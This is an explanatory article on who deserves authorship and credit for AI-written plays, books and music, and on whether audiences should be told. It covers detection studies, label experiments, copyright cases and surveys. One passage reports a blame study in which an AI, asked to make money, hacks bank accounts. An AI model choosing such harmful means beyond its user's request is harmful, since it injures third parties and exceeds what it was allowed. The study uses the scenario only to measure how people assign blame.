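# Disclosing AI authorship in the arts: who gets the credit, what audiences are told and how it changes their response

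## AI-written works: the questions of authorship, credit and disclosure

AI-written works are plays, novels, poems, songs and other pieces whose words or notes come wholly or partly from a generative model, a program that learns patterns from a large body of existing work and produces new material in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. The models that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models. In the 2020s their output became good enough that readers often take it for human work. This has led to a dispute about whose name belongs on such a piece and what its makers should tell the public or a publisher. Authors have already lost publishing deals, or seen their books withdrawn from sale, after accusations that they used AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

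### What models can write and what audiences notice

Until recently, length was the main limit on AI-written fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested excerpts of up to 450 words in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* because they judged that a model could not yet keep plot and theme coherent over thousands of words unaided. But Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* that a model can produce book-length fiction at almost no cost. They ran 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books on sale at Amazon through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model generated a text. It flagged more than 25% of the text in a fifth of the books.

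AI models could already write good short excerpts in 2025. In an experiment that year, writers with a master's degree in creative writing and three AI models, all since overtaken by newer ones, imitated prize-winning authors. Readers then chose between pairs of excerpts without being told who or what had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI ones for quality. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this training, the estimated chance of an expert picking the AI excerpt as the better written rose to 58%. For a general reader it was 70%.

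Most readers are poor at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the preprint of *Bot or not*, a study from Villanova University, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 905 people read a human-written story and an AI-generated one and guess the origin of each. They did no better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work that found 50–52% accuracy on written self-presentations, across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% on poems, slightly below chance. People do a little better with pictures. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work, and the median respondent got 60% right.

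The figures for music look starker but need care. Ipsos, a polling firm, asked 9,000 people to listen to two AI clips and one human clip (TRT World, *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks*, 2025). Deezer (2025), the streaming service that ran the survey with Ipsos, announced that 97% could not tell the difference. If passing meant identifying all three clips correctly, seven in eight listeners would fail by guessing. The follow-up survey produced more telling figures. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did have some.

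Some people can tell AI-written text from human writing. In *Bot or not*, participants who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but expertise in literature made no such difference. People who use language models daily for writing also identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Software can do this too: in *StoryScope* (2026), a classifier that looked only at narrative choices, not surface style, separated human stories from those of five models, scoring 93.9% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The texts therefore differ, but ordinary audiences mostly don't notice the difference in unlabeled works.

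### Authorship, credit and disclosure

A buyer learns who wrote a conventional novel from the name on its cover, which also gives the writer credit, and nobody expects any further account of how the book was made. When an AI model has a part in the writing, authorship (who made the work), credit (who gets named) and disclosure (who hears about the AI, and when) become separate questions.

A hypothetical example makes the questions of authorship, credit and disclosure easier to distinguish. A playwright outlines a 1,000-line play and writes 100 lines herself. A language model writes the other 900, producing several versions of each passage, and she chooses which to use.

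The author of a work is whoever made its expression and answers for it. Expression means the actual words, as opposed to the ideas behind them. Usually the person who made the words also answers for them. When a model has produced nine in ten lines of a play, only the playwright can defend a line to a director, apologise for it or face a lawsuit over it. How far choosing a line counts as making it is open to argument, and copyright law has its own tests.

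Credit means publicly naming a contributor. It can bring praise or payment, or merely give information. For example, a theatre could list the AI model in the programme next to the make of the lighting desk, and nobody would read the listing as praise.

The effect of disclosing AI use depends on who is told and when. A playwright might tell the theatre when she submits the script but never tell the public. The theatre might tell its audience on the booking page, in the programme, or in an interview after the last night. A theatregoer who would rather not pay for AI-generated dialogue can decide not to buy a ticket if the booking page mentions it, but the interview would come too late for that.

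Settling one of these questions leaves the others open. Suppose everyone agrees that the playwright is the sole author because she planned the play, chose every line and answers for all of it. That doesn't settle whether the theatre should tell the audience about the 900 lines. Or suppose the programme gives a full account of who did what. Two people who have read it can still disagree about whether she is the play's author, its co-author or something closer to its editor. Who gets credit on the poster is a separate decision. Her name could appear there alone with or without the account in the programme, just as a ghostwritten memoir carries the celebrity's name whether or not anyone admits to the ghostwriter.

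Amazon's self-publishing rules already treat credit and disclosure separately. Its *Content Guidelines* require a translated book to credit its translator. If the translator of an older translation is unknown, the publisher enters "Anonymous", so readers learn that there was a translator but not who it was. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, but this doesn't inform readers, and the guidelines set no matching rule about naming the model as a contributor. None of the 14,419 books that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues collected disclosed whether it contained AI-produced text.

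### From spell-checking to a single prompt

How much there is to disclose depends on what the model did, which can range by small degrees from correcting a comma to writing the whole book.

| What the model does | Whose words end up on the page | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | The writer's | AI-assisted |
| Does research, suggests ideas or an outline | The writer's | AI-assisted |
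| Rephrases passages that the writer drafted | A mixture | Open to dispute |
| Writes some passages while the writer writes others | Both, in separate parts | AI-generated in part |
| Writes a full draft from the writer's outline, which she then edits | Mostly the model's | AI-generated |
| Writes everything from one prompt | The model's | AI-generated |

The usual distinction is between using AI to help with the words and using it to produce them. Amazon had adopted a version of this distinction by September 2023, as Cader reported in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (2023). Amazon defines content as AI-generated if a tool created the actual text, images or translation, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if the person created it and used a tool only to brainstorm beforehand or to correct and improve the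 result. Authors don't have to disclose AI assistance. The 900 lines of the invented play are plainly AI-generated by this standard, and would remain so even if the playwright revised every one.

The rule has some odd consequences. If a writer reworks a model's draft sentence by sentence, the text still counts as AI-generated, but if a model "refines" a writer's draft in the same way, the text seems to count as AI-assisted, even though the two finished texts might contain the same share of human wording. The rule also ignores who came up with the ideas. If the model had devised the plot, the characters and the final twist and the playwright had written all 1,000 lines, the play would be AI-assisted and she would have nothing to report.

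Wording may not be the right place to draw the line. *StoryScope* argues that, as AI spreads through the writing industry, the test of original work shifts from how someone writes a story to how they conceive it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models can identify a text's author, also separates who wrote the prose from who had the ideas. The public may not care much about the distinction between assisted and generated work. In the survey that Wendel reported, 80% of people wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as on fully AI-generated tracks. The question was too broad to show whether they would still want a label on a song whose writer had asked a chatbot for a rhyme.

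### How a label experiment works

Whether the audience should be told about the 900 lines depends partly on how knowing about them affects people, which is harder to find out than it seems. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, respondents thought their own favourite picture was made by a human in 76.6% of cases, while other people thought so of the same pictures in only 54.6%. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it, and data of this kind can't fully separate the two.

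A label experiment tests whether the stated author changes how readers rate a text. The researcher divides readers at random into two groups, gives both the same text, and tells one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Because only the stated author differs, it must be the cause if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce. This difference is the label effect, and it is called a disclosure penalty when the AI label lowers the ratings. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, distinguish a finished product from the process behind it. In these terms, the experiment holds the product fixed and changes only what readers believe about the process. That belief is called an attribution, and it is always false for at least one group because the two groups are told different things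 about the same text.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran a simple experiment with 654 participants. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, then told half the participants that AI had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. Because Brown has a reputation, any difference between the two groups' responses might reflect respect for him as well as a preference for human writers over AI.

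In the first study of *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg gave some participants a human-written story and others an AI-generated one. They told half of each group that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had. This let them measure the effect of the text separately from the effect of the label. Readers rated the AI-generated story higher, but they rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it. A study that compared only honestly labelled stories would have combined these opposing effects and might have found almost no difference in ratings.

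A result based on one story could be a fluke, so researchers also vary the material. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants that included poetry and prose, first-person and third-person narration, and stories about aliens, animals and robots.

To compare results across such studies, researchers need a common unit. Suppose two groups rate the opening scene of the invented play on a seven-point scale. Readers who think a person wrote it give it 5.0 on average, and readers who think an AI wrote it give it 4.7. Whether 0.3 of a point is a lot depends on how much readers disagree with each other anyway. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, takes this into account by dividing the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard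 deviation, pooled across both groups). If the spread is 1.25, then:

d = (5.0 − 4.7) / 1.25 = 0.24

The gap is about a quarter of the typical spread (d = 0.24). By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the "human" group would rate the scene higher than a randomly chosen reader from the "AI" group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. If the readers had agreed more closely, with a spread of 0.6, the same 0.3-point gap would have given a d of 0.5.

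The size of d doesn't depend on the number of readers, but its precision does. With 50 people in each group, a measured d of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.63, which is compatible with the label having no effect. With 750 in each group, roughly the number under each label in *Bot or not*, the interval narrows to between 0.14 and 0.34.

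## Who the author is and whose names belong on the work

According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), the author's name on a conventional play identifies where the work came from, assigns credit and blame, and provides a basis for rights of ownership and recognition. For the play with 900 generated lines, one name no longer serves all these functions, and it is unclear who should get the praise.

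### Five tests of authorship

Suppose the model's 900 lines came as 60 passages of 15 lines each, and the model produced four versions of each passage. The playwright would then have read 3,600 lines, made 60 choices and thrown away 2,700. The table applies five possible tests of authorship to the result.

| The author is whoever... | Result for the play |
|---|---|
| produced the expression | The model for 900 lines, the playwright for 100 |
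| controlled the expression | The playwright for her 100 lines; open to dispute for the rest, because her outline fixed the events but not the wording |
| selected the expression | The playwright for all 1,000 lines |
| intended its meaning | The playwright, for as much of the play as she had in mind |
| answers for it | The playwright alone |

Counting contributions can't settle authorship until someone says which contributions matter. The model wrote nine lines for every one the playwright wrote, but she made more of the decisions if planning a scene or choosing a passage counts as one decision. If every word counts as a decision, the model made more, because a 15-line passage contains about a hundred words and she could only accept or reject them together.

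People sometimes have someone else make a work for them, so authorship can't depend only on who produced it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) discusses a man who had a printer rescale and combine a set of maps. His instructions were so exact that the printer only had to transcribe them, and the court held that the man was the author. In another case, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. An appeals court treated those suggestions as mere ideas, which didn't make the organisation a joint author. The two cases differ in how much the instructions left for the maker to decide.

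A prompt usually leaves a lot open. To show this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light, focus and setting. The image had the cat and the pipe but lacked the detailed wooden setting. The system chose the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again gave a very different picture. The Office concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as the output's authors.

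Newer models may follow such a prompt more closely, and the Office said that greater control could change its conclusion. For text, though, that control has a limit, because a prompt that determined every word of a speech would have to contain them all, leaving the model nothing to write.

Some of the people who sent comments to the Office thought that choosing among outputs could make up for a user's lack of control over them. One group compared a user who keeps prompting until the output matches her intention to a painter who dabs at a canvas until it matches her vision. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, disagreed and compared the same user to someone who spins a roulette wheel until it stops somewhere she likes. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, doesn't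 become the author of such a painting by finding it.

The Office sided with the Guild and Gervais. The gallery comparison works well for a single picture but less well for the playwright, because each passage she kept changed what she needed from the next. Someone who hung 60 paintings in an order that told a story would also have made something, even though they hadn't made the paintings themselves.

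The test of intended meaning also favours the playwright, but writers often find out what a scene means only after they have written it. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, proposes a test of authorship that allows for this. The test adapts "meaningful human control", a standard for judging whether people really direct an automated system. Cao accepts that a creator's reasons may form or change while she works with the model, but requires that she weigh them herself and that they alter the later course of the work. She must also be able to reject the direction the system tends to take and choose another.

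Two playwrights using AI might each make 60 choices. One keeps a version of a quarrel because the mother says nothing in it, realises that her silence is the real subject, and replans the last act around it. The other takes the first acceptable version each time and would have been as happy with the next. By Cao's test, the first has a much stronger claim to authorship, although both made the same number of choices. Nobody can apply this test by reading the script. Cao offers it mainly as a set of questions for creators to ask themselves, such as why they are keeping one character or melody and not another. Cao does not regard passing it as enough to establish authorship.

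Cao also ties authorship to taking responsibility for the work, which rules out the AI model as an author. But responsibility isn't enough to make someone an author. A plagiarist who signs a stolen poem and offers to defend every line still hasn't written it, and a theatre is responsible for the plays it puts on without being their author.

Taken together, the tests give the playwright a good claim to be the author of the play as a structure of events, characters and chosen passages, but a weak claim to have written the 900 lines. Those lines have no author if an author must both write the words and take responsibility for them.

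### What copyright law recognises

American law comes close to the same result. The courts have ruled on the easiest case, a work for which nobody claimed a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* quotes the appeals court's holding that the Copyright Act requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being". *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal.

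That ended Thaler's case but left open the harder question of how much human involvement is enough. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that by insisting the machine was the author, Thaler gave up the argument that he was the author himself. The same law firm wrote that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal "essentially" applied the principle nationwide, but that goes too far, because such a refusal isn't a ruling on the merits. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the human-authorship requirement in another case.

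Jason Allen's case is closer to the playwright's. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argued that Midjourney was a tool like a camera and relied on an 1884 Supreme Court case that upheld copyright in a photograph. But the photographer in that case had posed the sitter, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and evoked the expression, whereas Allen described a scene and Midjourney supplied the details.

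The number of prompts Allen used doesn't help his claim to authorship much. Copyright depends on originality rather than effort, and the U.S. Copyright Office likens repeated prompting to re-rolling dice because it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over each one. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) shows that Allen's case was still awaiting a ruling in July 2026, so no court had yet ruled on the Office's view of prompts in a case where the user claimed authorship for himself.

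The playwright would do better than Thaler or Allen under the Office's rules. She has copyright in her 100 lines and in any creative changes she made to the model's lines. She can also have it in the creative selection and arrangement of the whole. The Office reached a similar result in 2023 for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and Midjourney images. It decided that copyright covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images. On that reasoning, a rival could copy one of the model's speeches without the playwright's permission but couldn't copy the whole play. She also couldn't register the model as her co-author, because joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work, and the Office does not think a model can form such an intention.

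She would have to tell the Office about the 900 lines if she registered the play. Since March 2023 its guidance has required applicants to declare any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to describe what the human author contributed. The Office has registered hundreds of works on these terms. According to *The Generative Slate* (Jampol, 2025), it has also cancelled registrations whose applicants failed to disclose material contributions from AI. Film and television companies have another reason to ask about AI use, because a buyer may believe a script is fully protected and learn only later that nobody owns parts of it.

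This duty applies only to authors who register their work. Copyright exists from the moment someone writes a work down, so registration is optional, although American owners need it to enforce their rights in court. The declaration goes to a government office. A theatregoer could search the public record for it, but the rule doesn't require it to appear in the programme.

British law treats works with no human author differently. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. With generative AI, this will usually be the person who entered the prompts, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. The playwright might therefore hold copyright in Britain for lines that have no copyright in the United States. It is less clear how the section would apply to a play in which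 a human wrote only some of the lines.

Section 9(3) may not last. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* notes that a government consultation found the provision uncertain and little used. In March 2026 the government said it would prefer to end protection for wholly computer-generated works and keep it for AI-assisted works to which a person has contributed creatively (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). But it put off the decision, which left the provision in force (Mishcon de Reya, *Copyright and AI*, 2026).

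### Rights to be named

Owning a work and having one's name on it are separate rights. The 1988 Act gives the author of a play or novel the right to be named as its author, provided she has formally asserted it. That right does not cover computer-generated works, so section 9(3) may make the playwright the legal author of the generated lines without giving her any right to a credit for them.

The Act also lets people object when someone falsely names them as the author of a work. A novelist could use this right against a publisher who put her name on a book that a model had written in her style. The right wouldn't apply to the playwright who signs all 1,000 lines herself, because she has put nobody else's name on them. It belongs to the person wrongly named, so readers can't enforce it.

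The United States gives writers no general right to be credited for their work. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gives makers of paintings, sculptures and certain prints and photographs the right to claim authorship of their work and to keep their names off work they didn't make. Playwrights, novelists and screenwriters mostly rely on contracts, which for screenwriters include rules negotiated by their unions. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court largely prevented uncredited authors from using trademark law to demand credit. A famous novelist might still sue for false endorsement if their name appeared on an AI-generated book without permission.

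### Who could get the credit

The law leaves most of the decision about whom to credit to theatres, publishers and writers, so they need some other basis for choosing names. They could name any of the following: the person who prompted the model, the model, the company that built it and the writers whose work trained it.

The case for naming the person as the author depends on what she did besides prompting. The playwright planned the story and chose every passage. Someone who typed "write me a play about a lighthouse" and printed the result did little more than commission the play, so "commissioned by" would describe that role better than "by".

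The company influences every play written with its model, because it chose the training material and shaped how the model writes. One American court remarked that a person who supplies an idea for a program is no more its author than the person who supplies the disk. A model affects the words far more than a disk does, so the comparison understates the company's part. But the company knew nothing about this play and made no decisions about it, so it seems about right to name it as the maker of the model, as a record sleeve might name the maker of a piano.

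Writers whose work trained a model can claim credit because, as Cao points out, models learn from accumulated human writing and culture, so their apparent creative ability depends on collective human work. That is a serious argument for acknowledging those writers and perhaps for paying them, but it doesn't show how to credit them on a particular play. A general model learns from an enormous number of texts. Nobody can tell which writers influenced a given line, and listing them all wouldn't inform the audience. Defenders of the models may add that human playwrights also learn from earlier plays without listing them all in the programme.

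These objections weaken when one writer's work has a large and traceable influence. When Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained ChatGPT further on one novelist's complete works, readers of the resulting excerpts could have learned a good deal from that novelist's name. The acknowledgement would need careful wording, such as "from a model trained on the novels of" the named writer, because the name alone on a cover would be a false attribution. The writer might also refuse to be named, since the acknowledgement could look like an endorsement.

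### Can a model have a credit?

The usual objection to crediting the model is that nobody can hold it responsible. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Credit for a work should go only to those who deserve praise for it.
2. Only someone who could take the blame for a work deserves praise for it.
3. A model can't take the blame.
4. So a model should get no credit.

The second premise is plausible if praise means recognition that someone has earned. People can admire a chess program's move without thinking the program deserves a prize. But the first premise doesn't account for credits that only give information. Film credits name the brand of camera and sometimes a dog that appears in the film, though neither can be held responsible for the film. A credit can name a model on the same basis, so that the audience knows where the words came from.

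The better objection is that such a credit could change how audiences judge the people involved. After an AI-generated portrait sold at Christie's for $432,000, Epstein, Levine and colleagues found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who saw the AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently among those involved. According to Cao's account of the research, describing the AI as an "agent" moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer, even when the artist had made the final selection. If the programme billed the model as a co-writer, some of the audience might hold the playwright less responsible for a cruel joke she had chosen to keep.

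People are willing to blame machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. But blaming an AI doesn't compensate the people it harmed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that when mock jurors couldn't assign a share of the fault to the AI, they often shifted the blame to the user or even the victim.

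A model should not be listed as an author, because the author's name tells people whom to hold to account. It can still be named elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* does this in a statement on AI use, where the researchers name the models that helped with programming, proofreading and criticism, and say that GPT-6 Astra generated the comics that illustrate two of their scenarios. They also state that human members of the team took full responsibility for the results.

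### Less credit, the same blame

A playwright who gives a full account of how she used AI may get less credit for her play. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people who use AI lose credit for good results but keep the blame for bad ones. Good work takes less skill and effort with a model, so the user has to do more to earn full credit. But carelessness is still enough to earn blame, and using a model doesn't make the user less careless.

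Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested how far the public agrees. Between July and September 2023 they ran the same experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, with 1,802 people in the final sample. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. In different versions, Robin wrote the post by hand from information online, used an ordinary language model, or used a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

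The table shows how each kind of model changed the average rating compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its comparison group.

| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
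|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Credit clearly fell in all three countries, with effect sizes from 0.59 in China to 0.96 in the US. Blame did not fall significantly in any of them, and in the UK it rose, so British participants were harsher than the theory predicts. Blame also rose by 5.5 points in the US, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether AI use made a difference there.

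Participants gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one in every condition, including when Robin used no AI. That gap can't be an effect of AI, and the researchers themselves doubted that ratings of credit and blame were directly comparable. The evidence that AI affects credit and blame differently is that credit drops when Robin uses an ordinary model, while blame doesn't.

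Personalising the model restored much of the credit. Robin got 14 to 18 points more for using the personalised model than the ordinary one in the UK, the US and Singapore, while the 5-point difference in China was not significant. Some participants said they gave more credit because the output drew on Robin's own work. This suggests ordinary people think training data matters to credit, at least when the person who wrote it is also the user. The experiment didn't measure how much credit they would give to a stranger whose writing had trained the model.

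*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* later extended the finding on credit to pictures. Across two studies, 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings described as handmade, made by a standard image generator, or made by one personalised to the artist. Personalisation again raised credit compared with the standard generator, and it strengthened the artist's perceived claim to authorship and commercial rights.

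The evidence that blame stays with the person who used AI is less secure. Cao cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed less authorship and less responsibility to a creator who had more outside help, and this didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. If responsibility falls along with credit, the asymmetry is smaller than Porsdam Mann and colleagues supposed, and part of it isn't specific to AI. In the hacking experiment, people also blamed the AI more than its user. But that user had asked for something harmless and the AI chose the harmful means, whereas Robin had the finished post on screen and barely read it.

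The playwright is more like Robin, because she saw every line before the audience did. But she spent months outlining and choosing, while Robin did little more than press a button, so she might lose less credit, and the 12 to 25 points that Robin lost are not a reliable estimate for her. If she would still lose some credit, she has a motive to keep quiet about the model, and Earp and colleagues warn that the asymmetry could discourage people from acknowledging AI use.

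### What different credit lines tell an audience

Much of this depends on wording, because a short credit has to stand for a complicated process. For the play, the options include these:

| Credit line | What an audience would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| "By" the playwright | She wrote the dialogue |
| "By" the playwright "with" the model | The two worked as partners, in unknown proportions |
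| "Generated using" the model | The model wrote everything, perhaps from one prompt |
| "Conceived and edited by" the playwright, "text generated using" the model | She planned and shaped the play but wrote none of it |
| "By" the playwright, with a note that the model generated about 900 of the 1,000 lines from her outline and she chose every passage | Roughly what happened |

"By" is the most misleading credit about who wrote the words, though it correctly identifies who is responsible for the play. "With" is awkward because on a celebrity memoir it usually refers to a human ghostwriter. It also invites people to see the model as a colleague, the kind of framing that shifted responsibility in the research on AI art. "Generated using" avoids this by presenting the model as a tool, but it can hide the playwright's work. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that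 readers who saw that label assumed full automation. A theatre that printed "AI-generated" under the title would therefore describe most of the lines accurately but would probably mislead its audience about how the play was made.

Softer wording can understate the AI's role. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people a human-written news article, in some cases with a line saying that its author had created it "with assistance from" AI tools. The line lowered their ratings, but by less than 0.15 of a point on a seven-point scale. A playwright might be tempted to use the same phrase to protect her reputation, even if AI had written nine-tenths of the dialogue, which is more than "assistance" suggests.

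Only the full note covers both the lines and the decisions. It is too long for a poster but would fit in a programme or on a booking page, much as music databases have separate fields for different contributors. Some people will still miss it. About a fifth of the participants in Cheong and colleagues' study couldn't correctly recall whether the article had carried an AI disclosure.

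## Whether audiences are wronged when they are not told

Suppose the theatre prints "by" and the playwright's name, and she tells nobody about the 900 generated lines. The main argument that she wrongs the people who buy tickets is about deception:

1. A human name on a work leads its audience to believe that a person wrote it.
2. That belief matters to whether people buy the work, attend it or open themselves to it.
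3. Knowingly leaving people with a false belief that matters to their choice wrongs them, unless they have consented or a known convention permits it.
4. Audiences have not consented to undisclosed AI-generated work, and no known convention permits it.
5. So a writer who knowingly lets her name stand alone on AI-generated work wrongs its audience.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

The playwright could keep her secret in several ways. If she tells an interviewer that she wrote every line, she lies. If she says truthfully that she spent eight months on the dialogue, she misleads him, because he will assume she wrote it. If the subject never comes up, she withholds information.

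The philosopher Jennifer Saul has argued that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them, though many people think it is, because the speaker is trying to produce the same false belief either way. Silence is harder to condemn, because nobody has to correct every mistake they notice. A bookseller who overhears a customer say that the shop next door closes on Mondays can let him go on thinking so. In a 1977 paper on deception, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished causing a false belief from allowing someone to acquire or keep one. The bookseller only allows it. The playwright's silence is closer to misleading, because she put her name on the script, which leads the audience to believe she wrote it, and she earns money from that belief. Amazon falls between the bookseller and the playwright, since it sells readers the book without passing on what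 the author disclosed.

It also matters what the false belief is about. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, imagine a funeral at which an old friend of the dead woman gives a moving eulogy that an AI wrote. The friend's feelings for her may be sincere, but the mourners also believe, falsely, that the eulogy came from those feelings. Similarly, the playwright may understand grief very well, but a generated speech about grief is poor evidence that she does.

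Sahebi and Montefiore think this deception is more serious than letting a colleague believe you tidied your meeting notes yourself. But they allow that it could be permissible, for example if the friend was too distraught to write anything in time. A playwright with a commission and a deadline would find that excuse harder to make.

### What a name leads people to believe

Readers know that publishers edit books, so an uncredited editor doesn't normally deceive anyone. Gordon Lish stretched this convention when he cut some of Raymond Carver's stories by more than half and changed their endings. Readers who learned about it years later had reason to wonder whose spare style they had admired. Editing is acceptable without a credit because readers expect it and most of the words are still the author's. An AI that corrects or trims a draft is similar in both respects, unlike one that writes nine-tenths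 of the dialogue.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) makes much the same distinction for academic publishing. It would let researchers use AI for proofreading and rephrasing without disclosing it, but treats undisclosed generation of whole sections as "the new ghost authorship".

Painters have long used assistants, and buyers of large workshop pictures knew it. But Rubens told buyers when they might care about the difference. In 1618 he offered a group of paintings to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton, with a list that separated the pictures he had painted himself from those his pupils had painted and he had retouched. The list also noted that another painter, Frans Snyders, had done the eagle in one of them. The playwright could compare herself to the master of a workshop, since she designed the play and approved every passage. But the comparison also suggests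 that she should tell the theatre how much of the work she did herself, as Rubens told Carleton.

Pop music shows that audiences care about some contributions more than others. Session musicians played most of the instruments on the Byrds' "Mr. Tambourine Man" in 1965, but members of the band sang, and there was no great scandal. Milli Vanilli lost a Grammy in 1990 after it came out that the duo, whom the public had taken to be the singers, hadn't sung on their own album.

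A playwright is credited mainly for the story and the dialogue. If a model generated the dialogue, her case is closer to Milli Vanilli's than to the Byrds', although she can fairly say that the story is hers. If the model wrote only the safety announcement before the show, nobody would form a false belief about her work.

Few people seem to expect AI-generated dialogue when they go to the theatre. The Stage's *Theatre among safest art forms amid rise of AI* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults for the Royal Philharmonic Orchestra, in which 78% thought AI would not touch human creativity in theatre by 2050. The question was about whether AI would replace people in future, so it doesn't measure what audiences assume about a particular script. But someone who gave that answer would probably be surprised to learn about the 900 lines.

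### Whether people care who wrote it

Most people say they want to know when AI has been used in a creative work. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about books, 56% wanted to be told of any AI contribution, and another 19% wanted to know if AI had helped with at least a tenth of the content. Creative Australia's *More Australians attending arts than ever, but cost is a growing barrier* (2026) found that 82% of a national sample of 9,065 people thought it important to disclose the use of AI in a creative work. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) reports that 93% of American consumers wanted viewers to be told about its use in film and television, including 21% who thought this necessary only for major uses.

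Museum visitors had similar views. In NEMO's *US survey explores museum visitors' attitudes towards AI*, nearly half wanted to be told whenever a museum used AI to generate content, and a further 36% thought this particularly important for exhibitions. None of these surveys targeted theatregoers, so they are only a rough guide to what the playwright's audience would want.

The argument also requires more than evidence that people want to know. People can easily tell a pollster that they would like more information, and a reader could want to know about the AI and buy the book anyway. Questions about how people would react are more useful. In YouGov's survey, 61% expected to feel less fulfilled if they discovered that AI had written a book. For literary fiction, 54% expected to feel much less fulfilled, compared with 43% for business and self-help books.

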